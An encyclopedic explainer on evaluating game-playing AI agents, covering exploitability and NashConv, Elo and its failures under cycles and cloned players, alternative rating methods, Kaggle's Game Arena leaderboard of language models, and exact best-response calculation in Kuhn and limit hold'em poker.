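# Exploitability and average performance as measures of strategic skill in AI agents

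## Exploitability and average performance defined

Researchers measure how well an AI agent plays a competitive game, such as poker or Go, in two main ways. Average performance is the agent's mean result over a chosen set of opponents, usually given as a win rate or an Elo rating, a single number fitted to match results. Exploitability is how far the agent falls short of perfect play when it meets the opponent best able to beat it. The two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

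Testing an agent against a set of opponents measures its average performance against them. Even if the agent beats them all, it might lose to an opponent that had studied it first. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) argue that a good agent has to do well both on average and against such an opponent. Average return is the usual measure in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. People who work on poker and other games of hidden information more often ask how an agent would fare against a "potential nemesis".

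### Strategies and the value of a game

A strategy, which machine-learning papers usually call a policy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face in a game. "Always play rock" is a strategy for rock-paper-scissors, and so is "play each move a third of the time". Game theorists call the second a mixed strategy because it leaves the choice partly to chance. A poker strategy has to cover every hand the player might hold after every possible sequence of bets, so writing one down can take an enormous table.

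An agent's strategy is determined by how often it actually takes each action, even if it intended different frequencies. In language models, the two can differ widely. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, and the choices were skewed. They then told the models to write out a random string first and use it to make the choice. With three equally likely options, this cut the distance between the intended and actual frequencies by 85 to 98 percent in the five models they tested. If a model can state the right probabilities for rock-paper-scissors but plays rock too often, an opponent can exploit it.

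Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Fix one player's strategy in such a game. The best response is the strategy that earns the most against it. A cautious player can reason backwards from this: assume the opponent will always find the best response, and choose the strategy that comes out least badly. The average result of that choice is the game value, the amount a player can guarantee if both sides play perfectly. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, state the result that makes the idea work, the minimax theorem:

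v₁ = max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is player 1's average winnings. The highest average that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest average that player 2 can hold player 1 to. Player 2's value is the negative of this number. In rock-paper-scissors both values are zero, because the players are in identical positions. In a game where one side acts first, one position may have a higher value than the other.

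A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game value on average against any opponent. This limits the player's average losses but does not guarantee winning. The equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, even though playing paper would win every time.

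### The formulas

Write b(s₁) for a best response to player 1's strategy s₁. The exploitability of that strategy is the game value minus what the strategy earns against the best response:

exploitability(s₁) = v₁ − u₁(s₁, b(s₁))

Exploitability can never be negative, since no strategy guarantees more than the game value. If it is zero, no opponent can beat the strategy on average, apart from any advantage that comes from the opponent's seat. This guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games.

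Average performance also uses u₁(s₁, s₂). The tester picks a pool of opponents, records the agent's result against each one and takes the mean, which may be weighted. Exploitability instead uses the agent's lowest result across all possible opponent strategies, including those nobody has ever played. Changing the pool can therefore change an agent's average but not its exploitability.

The formula for one strategy has a practical drawback. It requires the game value, and in a large game that can be as hard to find as perfect play itself. Davis and colleagues get round this by scoring a pair of strategies, one for each seat, and averaging:

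exploitability(s₁, s₂) = ½ [exploitability(s₁) + exploitability(s₂)]

The two game values are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum. This leaves half the total that two best responders would win, one playing against s₁ and the other against s₂. Researchers can therefore measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium without knowing the equilibrium or the value of the game.

Many papers report the sum without halving it, under the name NashConv. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of players as the total that the players could gain if each, separately, switched to a best response while the others stayed put:

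NashConv(s) = sum over players i of [uᵢ(best response of i, the others' strategies) − uᵢ(s)]

With two players in a zero-sum game, NashConv is exactly twice the averaged exploitability.

Papers differ on whether "exploitability" means NashConv itself or NashConv divided by the number of players. The 2017 paper notes that "exploitability" is the usual word for NashConv when there are two players, and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) also uses the word for the full sum. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) divides by two. Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, but a few pages later they give 4.78 as the exploitability of a poker agent whose NashConv is also 4.78 in their results. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier experiments, puts everything on the halved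 scale for consistency. Anyone comparing figures across papers also has to put them on one scale, or risk being off by a factor of two.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent. A win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, the agent wins with rock, loses with paper and ties with scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 per game. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it wins only with scissors and loses with rock, for an average of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

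| Opponent | Agent playing 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Uniform agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.1 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.3 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.2 | 0 |

An opponent that mixes its moves gets a weighted average of the rows, so it cannot do better than the best single row. Always playing paper is therefore the best response. The game value is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 per game. The uniform agent's exploitability is 0.

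Now suppose the tester's pool consists of players who always throw scissors and players who always throw paper. The skewed agent has a positive average as long as the paper players make up less than 40 percent of the pool. If the pool contains only scissors players, the skewed agent averages +0.2 and the uniform agent averages 0, so the skewed agent looks clearly better. More games against that pool would make the +0.2 estimate more precise but would never reveal the skewed agent's weakness against paper.

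Because NashConv is twice the averaged exploitability, a score of 0.3 is ambiguous unless the report names the metric. If the same agent occupies both seats, the pair's averaged exploitability is 0.3 and its NashConv is 0.6. If a uniform player takes one of the seats, the average is 0.15 and NashConv is 0.3.

The two measures can also rank real programs differently. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues gathered 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, mostly from two competitions held in the early 2000s, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. They recorded each program's average score against the pool and the largest score that any member of the pool achieved against it. A program called PhasenBott averaged +232 points a match, compared with +152 for another called Shofar. But Shofar ranked higher by worst result, because no member of the pool took more than about 17 points from it, while one could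 take about 112 from PhasenBott. The uniform strategy averaged zero, while always playing rock lost 610 points a match on average and all 1,000 to its worst opponent.

The worst result within a pool is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a stronger exploiter may exist outside the pool. When the same researchers trained agents against each program separately, the best of those agents won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best exploiter in the pool.

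Many of these programs change their play during a match. If the whole match counts as the game, each program still has a fixed strategy, which includes its rule for reacting to earlier rounds. A best response is then whatever earns the most against that strategy over all 1,000 rounds.

### Fixed, worst-case and adaptive opponents

A fixed opponent, such as the always-scissors player or the uniform player, plays the same strategy whatever the agent does. A worst-case opponent plays a best response, as if it knew the agent's full strategy and had unlimited time to compute it. An adaptive opponent learns about the agent during or between games, but it sees a limited number of rounds, has limited computation, and may learn by a crude method. Exploitability measures the agent's result against a worst-case opponent, although most real contests involve adaptive opponents.

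Sometimes the difference is small, because even a very simple learner can find an agent's worst case. One of the programs in the rock-paper-scissors pool, FreqBot2, counts the opponent's moves and plays whatever beats the most frequent one. When a program like this plays the skewed agent from the worked example, rock is the clear leader in the count after ten rounds in only about two-thirds of matches. After a hundred rounds, rock leads in about 99% of matches, and the program is playing paper, the best response, almost every round.

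Exploitability doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Davis and colleagues compare two equally exploitable strategies. One loses the maximum whenever the opponent opens with a particular action, while the other loses the same amount only when the opponent follows a particular plan from start to finish. An opponent learning by trial would probably find the first weakness quickly and might never find the second. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess agent that loses only to one very clever line of play is better than one that always resigns, yet both are maximally exploitable.

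Davis and colleagues put all these opponents into one framework. A response function f takes the agent's strategy and returns the strategy an opponent will use against it, and the agent's score is its result against that reply:

score(s₁) = u₁(s₁, f(s₁))

If f always returns the same strategy, the score is the agent's result against a fixed opponent. If f returns a best response, the score is the worst-case result from which exploitability is calculated. Between these extremes, f represents an opponent that adapts with more or less skill. The experiments used UCT, a search method that builds its reply from sampled play against the agent. With no samples it plays at random, and as the samples increase it approaches a best response.

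They tested this in Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards. One strategy was so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent could win only 0.002 bets a game from it. The others were trained to do well against UCT learners with a given number of samples. These strategies were highly exploitable, but they earned more than the near-equilibrium strategy against any learner with no more samples than they had trained for. Learners with far more samples beat them. The better strategy therefore depended on how much the opponent could learn, which exploitability does not measure.

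A player who adapts can also be exploited. Someone who knows that the opponent is counting moves can throw rock until the opponent settles on paper, then switch to scissors and win every round until scissors overtakes rock in the count. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in experiments where people and language models play 300-round matches against 15 simple programs. Some of the programs follow a set rule 90 percent of the time, and others track patterns in the player's past moves and always play to beat the predicted next one. A player can exploit any of the programs, including those that adapt, by working out how it chooses its moves.

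How close an adaptive opponent comes to the worst case depends largely on its access to the agent. An opponent at a poker table sees a limited number of hands and has to learn while its own money is at stake. Davis and colleagues doubt that a player whose strategy stays private needs to fear being fully exploited, since in large games computing a best response during play is likely to take too much computation even for an opponent who knows the strategy. An attacker with a copy of a fixed agent is in a stronger position because it can practise against the copy for as long as its resources allow and prepare a reply before the real contest.

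## How win rates and Elo ratings are computed, and what they miss

To measure average performance, a tester chooses a pool of agents, schedules matches between them and counts the results. One seat is often better than the other, so each pair plays equally often in both arrangements. For example, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first mover won 61.6 percent of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game in which the players cannot see each other's stones, in data from the competition site Kaggle. Testers can also reuse the same random starting conditions when they swap the seats. In poker, each player then gets a turn with the same cards, which cancels out much of the luck of the deal.

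The simplest score is a win rate, with each draw counting as half a win. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, point out that a plain average over a pool treats every opponent as equally likely to appear, whereas a real opponent will favour its strongest strategies. Win rates are also hard to compare when agents have faced different opponents, since winning 60 percent of games against a strong field may take more skill than winning 80 percent against a weak one. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, adjust for opponents' strength.

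### Fitting the ratings

Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the difference between two ratings gives a predicted chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400))

Elo predicts that a player wins 64 percent of the time with a 100-point lead, 76 percent with a 200-point lead, and 91 percent with a 400-point lead. The predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves them unchanged. Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength γᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength by 400 gives an Elo rating.

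Chess federations update ratings after each game. The winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected result moves more of them:

new rᵢ = old rᵢ + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, traditionally 16 or 32. If K is 32, a player with a 64 percent chance of winning gains about 11.5 points for a win and drops about 20.5 for a loss.

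Human players improve and decline, so it makes sense to keep adjusting their ratings. A frozen AI agent's strategy stays the same, so testers can instead fit all the ratings at once by finding the set that makes the recorded results most probable. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that when every pair counts equally, each player's predicted total of wins under this fit matches its actual total. Ranking by Elo therefore gives the same order as ranking by win rate in a full round-robin.

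### When one number per player is enough

The Elo formula makes odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula requires A to beat C at 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time. Real players may do something else. Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition for a set of ratings to reproduce every win probability in the pool. Writing pᵢⱼ for the true chance that i beats j, the following has to hold for every three players i, j and k:

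log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0

The odds around any loop of three players must multiply to 1. Here, 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1.

This is a stronger requirement than transitivity, which only says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of transitive three-player games in which Elo can rank the players in the wrong order. Suppose the first player beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, while the second beats the third 95 percent of the time. The first player is the best of the three head-to-head, but the second wins more games in total because it beats the weakest player far more often. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts the second player about 77 points ahead of the first, which implies that the first wins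 only 39 percent of their games against each other, when it actually wins 55 percent.

When the condition fails, the log-odds between any two players split into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and a difference in ratings can express only the transitive part. Balduzzi and colleagues describe Elo as essentially an average in log-odds, and averaging discards the cyclic part. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic, so all three moves get the same rating and the formula predicts an even match between paper and rock.

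### Copied players and uneven schedules

In a milder cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If all pairs play equally often, every player wins half its games, so all three ratings are equal.

If a second copy of B enters under another name, A's win rate rises from 50 to 57 percent because it usually beats B, and C's falls to 43 percent because it usually loses to B. By symmetry, both copies of B keep an Elo rating of zero, while A's rating rises by x points and C's falls by x. A's predicted wins against the two Bs and C must add up to its actual total of 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7, which happens when x is about 35.

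| Player | Rating in the pool A, B, C | Rating after a copy of B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +35 |
| B (and its copy) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −35 |

The agents play as before, but their Elo ratings now imply that A beats C 60 percent of the time, when C actually beats A 70 percent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, A would be rated about 109 points above them and C about 109 below, and A's predicted chance of beating C would rise to 78 percent. More games would not correct the error, because it comes from the make-up of the pool.

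Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With ten copies of B, the Elo ratings imply that A beats C only about 63 percent of the time. Near-copies are common in AI testing, where a developer may enter several versions of one model.

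Elo ratings can also depend on the schedule of matches. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the loop condition fails, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules without loops, which the 70 percent cycle can illustrate. If A plays B and B plays C, but A and C never meet, the ratings fit both sets of results perfectly, with A 147 points above B and 294 above C. If A and B are the pair that never meet, B comes first, C second and A last. They also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has a single set of ratings at which no further change is expected, so the ratings can appear settled even though they depend on who played whom.

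### Kaggle's Game Arena

Game Arena, which Kaggle runs with Google DeepMind, is a large current example of this kind of testing. By November 2026 it had ratings for 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on 147,015 episodes across ten games. An episode is one complete match, which in poker means 100 hands. The other games include chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dark Hex, a bargaining game and a team word game similar to Codenames.

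In the system Plomecka and colleagues describe, a scheduler starts each game with a target number of episodes, usually 20, for each pair of models in each seat order. It periodically fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and computes a confidence level for which model in each pair is stronger. Once that confidence exceeds 95 percent, the scheduler starts to cut the pair's target, which saves money on settled match-ups. Pairs rated within 40 points of each other played about 96 percent of their maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16 percent. A second fit combines all ten games into one rating per model, giving each game the same total weight so that a game with many episodes cannot dominate.

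| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 |

The 63-point gap between first and second place predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon will win about 59 percent of the points in games against Gemini 4 Argon. Against GPT-6 Luna, which has the lowest rating at 78, it should win about 88 percent.

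Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard assumes one transitive strength can sum up a model's play across all the games, and that the ratings are "conditional on the model pool, game set, filtering policy, and observed episodes". In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated less than four points apart, but which model won their direct matches depended on the game. Opus won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 across four board games, while Sol won all eight chess games and took poker by 118 matches to 82.

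The pool of opponents also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 between the 23-model release and the 39-model release, although its own entry had not changed. The testers had added 16 models and upgraded the software around eight of the old ones. GPT-5.5's 95 percent intervals from the two releases do not overlap, because they account for chance in the sampled games but not for changes in the opposition.

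The schedule dependence that Hamilton and colleagues proved also appears here. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under the scheduler's rules. The top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their full-data ratings, which Plomecka and colleagues traced to how games were allocated. A model's lead over an opponent can differ greatly from game to game, and the simulated scheduler stopped lopsided match-ups sooner than the live one had. The returning model therefore played a larger share of close contests, which pulled its rating towards the middle.

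### Ratings that weigh the pool differently

Researchers have proposed several repairs that keep the same match results but use them in another way. The most direct is to give each player more than one number. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, from Balduzzi and colleagues, player i has a rating rᵢ plus two extra numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

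The ratings are now in natural-log units. The extra term changes sign when the players swap places, and it can represent a cycle by favoring the first player over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. For the 70 percent cycle, the fit gives all three players the same r and places their (a, b) pairs at the corners of a triangle around the origin.

Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one that used a value network to estimate who was winning and one that used a policy network to suggest moves.

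| Match | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network version beats policy-network version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value-network version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Ordinary Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extra numbers correct the predictions, but they don't show which program is best, because a list of numbers for each player doesn't give a ranking. Copies of a player can still distort these numbers.

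Nash averaging, from the same 2018 paper, deals with the copies. It uses the results table to define a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a mix of agents from the pool. A player's payoff is the average log-odds of their agents beating the other player's. Because the game is zero-sum, it has a Nash equilibrium, a mix that no other mix from the pool can beat on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across agents. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mix.

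In the 70 percent cycle, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each player, and all three ratings are zero. When the copy of B joins, the two Bs split B's third equally, and the ratings stay at zero, as they should. The method also works with tasks in place of opponents. On 54 Atari video games, a plain average ranked the best AI agents of the time ahead of humans, whereas Nash averaging ranked humans tied for first.

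If one agent beats all the others, the method gives it all the weight, so everyone else's rating depends only on results against it. Small changes in the data can also make ratings jump. Balduzzi and colleagues give a three-player example in which a tiny change drops one player from level with the rest to 1.5 below in log-odds, or about 260 Elo points. In their paper on social choice, Lanctot and colleagues add that the method can give all the weight to a handful of tasks and ignore the rest, and that it is sensitive to which agents are in the set.

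AlphaRank (2019) scores agents using a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. In the model, a population uses one agent at a time and occasionally switches to another, and it is more likely to switch to agents that do well against the current one. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population uses it. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that this method gives a unique answer and remains practical to compute in games with more than two players, where Nash equilibria are hard to find and choose between.

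Voting methods use only the order in which agents are ranked, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one count the same within a single vote. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a vote that ranks the agents, then combine the votes using rules from the theory of elections. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which finds the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins between pairs of agents. An agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head votes wins, and adding copies of an agent does not change the result. Repeatedly removing the winners and solving again produces a full ranking, in which agents that form a cycle share a place.

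The clone-proof ratings described above assume either two sides or a set of votes. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone-proof rating to games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. One of its examples is Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The paper treats this as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt. Anyone can submit any number of similar prompts there, so a method that ignores copies also resists attempts to flood the site with prompts that favour one model. The method starts from a joint plan for all the players and measures how much a player would gain by abandoning it for one fixed choice. It picks the plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Each choice's remaining gain is its rating, which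 is zero at best and negative for choices that would lower the player's payoff.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes a method that stays closer to Elo. It changes the Bradley-Terry fit so that similar prompts and answers share their influence, and each additional near-duplicate comparison counts for less.

### Weaknesses that no pool member exploits

All these methods take the same input, a table of results between members of the pool. If two agents have identical results against everyone in the pool, any method that uses only this table must give them the same rating, however it weighs the entries, even if one of them would lose every game to some opponent outside the pool.

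The skewed rock-paper-scissors agent from earlier loses 0.3 a game to an opponent who always throws paper. In a pool with one player who always throws rock and another who always throws scissors, it beats both on average. A plain average of the scores ranks the rock player first, because that player wins every game against scissors. Nash averaging on the same scores ranks the skewed agent first and gives it all the weight, because it beats both other players. The results don't show its weakness against paper, because no player in the pool always throws paper.

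If the paper player joins the pool, Nash averaging rates all four at zero, and the skewed agent's false lead disappears. The rating still doesn't show the agent's loss of 0.3, which is visible only as the worst entry in its row. The correction also depends on someone thinking to add the paper player, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors. Large games usually have too many possible strategies to list, as Marris, Lanctot and colleagues observe in the 2022 paper, so researchers keep a subset and study how its members do against one another. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on Nash averaging with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents.

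Immunity to copies means that adding redundant opponents doesn't change the ratings. This doesn't help here, because a new exploiter is not redundant, and a rating method cannot produce one.

### How transitive real games are

Elo is still used despite these criticisms partly because it doesn't require every pair to meet. If A and C have both played B, those games help predict how A would do against C. Plomecka and colleagues checked this on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played one another in full. Replaying it with their scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 games on average and put 98.9 percent of pairs in the same order as the complete tournament.

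The order of the models can also be more stable than their ratings. Although GPT-5.5 lost 27 points when the Game Arena pool grew, only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models with unchanged entries switched order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking agents from a limited number of samples and found Elo "a consistently reliable choice" in practice, despite its known failures in theory. A newer method based on voting did about as well as Elo on artificial data and clearly better on Atari results.

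Elo often predicts well even when its assumptions are false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested records from real games and found that they do not follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths. Elo and its close relatives still predicted the next result better than more complex systems in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and Renju, a board game similar to five in a row. A model with more numbers per player can represent cycles, but it has to estimate those extra numbers from the same few games.

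How much the cycles matter depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues measured this by fitting two numbers to each player, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every player's consistency is positive, the fitted game is transitive. They used more than 4.7 million chess games between highly rated players on Lichess and more than 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. For chess, the fit was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft was less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times, though they still judge both games to be transitive on the whole. Among games between computer programs, Go was mostly transitive. The cyclic games in their collection were Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, and Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields.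 Their two-number model improved most on Elo's predictions in these games.

Lanctot et al. (2023) cite earlier work that found cycles in human chess, the game Elo ratings were made for, and a study that found large parts of the strategy space in real games to be "extremely non-transitive". Records of games between serious players can look more transitive than the game itself, because these players have mostly learned to avoid obvious mistakes and tend to differ in how well they play. Such records leave out most of the strategies that the rules allow, and a missing strategy can still create a cycle. In Go, researchers have trained an adversary that beats a superhuman program but loses to human amateurs, whom the program would easily beat.

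## Computing exploitability exactly in small games and limit poker

A tester who knows an agent's complete strategy can find its weaknesses without a pool of opponents. If the game is small enough, a computer can calculate the best response to that strategy, which gives the agent's exact exploitability. Before 2011, poker researchers could do this only for toy games. They can now do it for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes that people play for high stakes.

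### Finding a best response

The agent's strategy stays fixed during the calculation, so each of the agent's moves is a chance event with known probabilities, like the deal of a card. Only the opponent has decisions to make.

In chess, that opponent could see the whole position before choosing a move. In poker it cannot see the agent's cards, so it has to pick the action that earns the most on average across all the hands the agent might hold. The game states that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to treat them all alike. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the standard method:

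1. Give each possible deal its probability.
2. Go forward through the game. Whenever the agent acts, multiply the weight of each hand it might hold by the probability that it takes that action with that hand.
3. Wherever the game can end, multiply the opponent's winnings against each hand by that hand's weight, and add up the results.
4. Go back towards the start. Where the opponent has a choice, keep the action with the highest total. Where the agent or the dealer acts, add the totals of the branches together.

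The total at the start of the game is what the best response wins on average.

The exact computation visits each game state once, which is far quicker than testing every possible strategy. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, has 27 strategies for one player and 64 for the other, counting only those that make no random choices (Kuhn, 1950, *Simplified Two-Person Poker*). Leduc Hold'em has more than 10⁸⁶ (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*).

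### Kuhn poker by hand

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 can check or bet one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 can either check, which ends the hand, or bet one chip, in which case player 1 calls or folds. The higher card wins unless someone folds. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise. With perfect play on both sides, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

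Suppose player 2 bets and calls only with the king. Each of the six deals has probability 1/6. To find player 1's best response, we can start with the deals where player 1 holds the queen. Player 2 then holds either the jack or the king, each with weight 1/6.

If player 1 checks the queen and player 2 bets, the weight on the jack drops to zero, because player 2 never bets a jack. Folding against the king totals −1/6 and calling totals −2/6, so player 1 should fold. If player 2 checks, player 2 has the jack and player 1 wins one chip, for a total of +1/6. Checking the queen is therefore worth 0. If player 1 bets the queen, player 2 folds the jack and calls with the king, so player 1 wins one chip against the jack and loses two against the king, for a total of −1/6.

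The same steps give the totals for the other two cards.

| Player 1's card | Total from betting | Total from checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −2/6 | Bet |
| Queen | −1/6 | 0 | Check, and fold to a bet |
| King | +2/6 | +2/6 | Either |

Adding the best total for each card gives −1/6 + 0 + 2/6 = 1/6. Much of this comes from bluffing with the jack, which works because player 2 folds the queen. Player 2 should be able to win 1/18 per hand and instead loses 1/6, so the strategy's exploitability in this seat is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9.

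Against a weak player 1 who always checks and always calls, the same strategy wins two chips with the king, breaks even with the queen and loses one chip with the jack, for an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand. No strategy can win more against this opponent. The equilibrium strategy for player 2 also bluffs with the jack a third of the time, and each bluff loses an extra chip because this opponent never folds. It averages only 2/9 of a chip per hand (which matches the exploitability figure by coincidence). A test against this opponent would therefore rank the exploitable strategy above the unexploitable one.

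Suppose an agent in Kuhn poker always checks and calls as player 1, and bets and calls only with the king as player 2. Best responses win an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand against the first strategy and 1/6 against the second. The agent's exploitability across both seats is the average of the two, 1/4.

The best-response value is also the most an agent can win on average against a given opponent, so it can be used to score agents that try to exploit others. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes this value exactly for a set of simple Kuhn poker opponents and reports its own agent's winnings as a fraction of it. By that measure, the king-only strategy scores 100 percent against the player who always checks and calls.

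### Making the calculation feasible for limit hold'em

In heads-up limit hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, so a computer examining three billion states a second would need about ten years to visit them all. They cut the work to about a day with four changes that keep the answer exact.

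One change was to reorganize the search. The standard method goes through the game separately for each hand the responder might hold, looking up the agent's strategy each time. The agent cannot see the responder's cards, so these lookups give the same probabilities every time. Johanson and colleagues instead go once through the public events, which are the bets and shared cards that a spectator would see. They carry forward a list of weights for the agent's possible hands (up to 1,326) and bring back a list of values for the responder's hands. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

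At the end of a game, the best-response calculation sorts the possible hands by strength instead of comparing every pair, which would take more than a million comparisons. The value of a responder's hand then depends only on the total weight of the hands below it and above it, and those totals need only a small adjustment from one hand to the next. A further correction removes cases in which both players would hold the same card. The whole step runs 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.

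The program can also treat many deals as one, because a two of hearts is as good as a two of spades until other cards make one suit more useful. This made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work was divided into 24,570 independent pieces, which took about 4.5 minutes each. Running them in parallel on 72 processors took just over a day, compared with the 76 days one processor would have needed.

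### The competition programs

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB per hand). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mBB per hand. A program that always folds loses 750, because it gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. A program that always calls has an exploitability of 1,163, so it would lose less to the opponent that best exploits it if it folded every hand.

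Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the programmers' cooperation. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) gives more of the head-to-head results. Figures in the table are in mBB per hand, and the ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO |
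|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 | +2 ± 4 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 | +9 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | +1 ± 5 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | +7 ± 5 |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | – |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 |

Rockhopper won the competition's run-off event, although it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. The three least exploitable programs all finished within 7 mBB of Rockhopper in direct play. It would be hard to tell from these matches that a perfect opponent could win 135 mBB per hand from one of the three and 237 from another.

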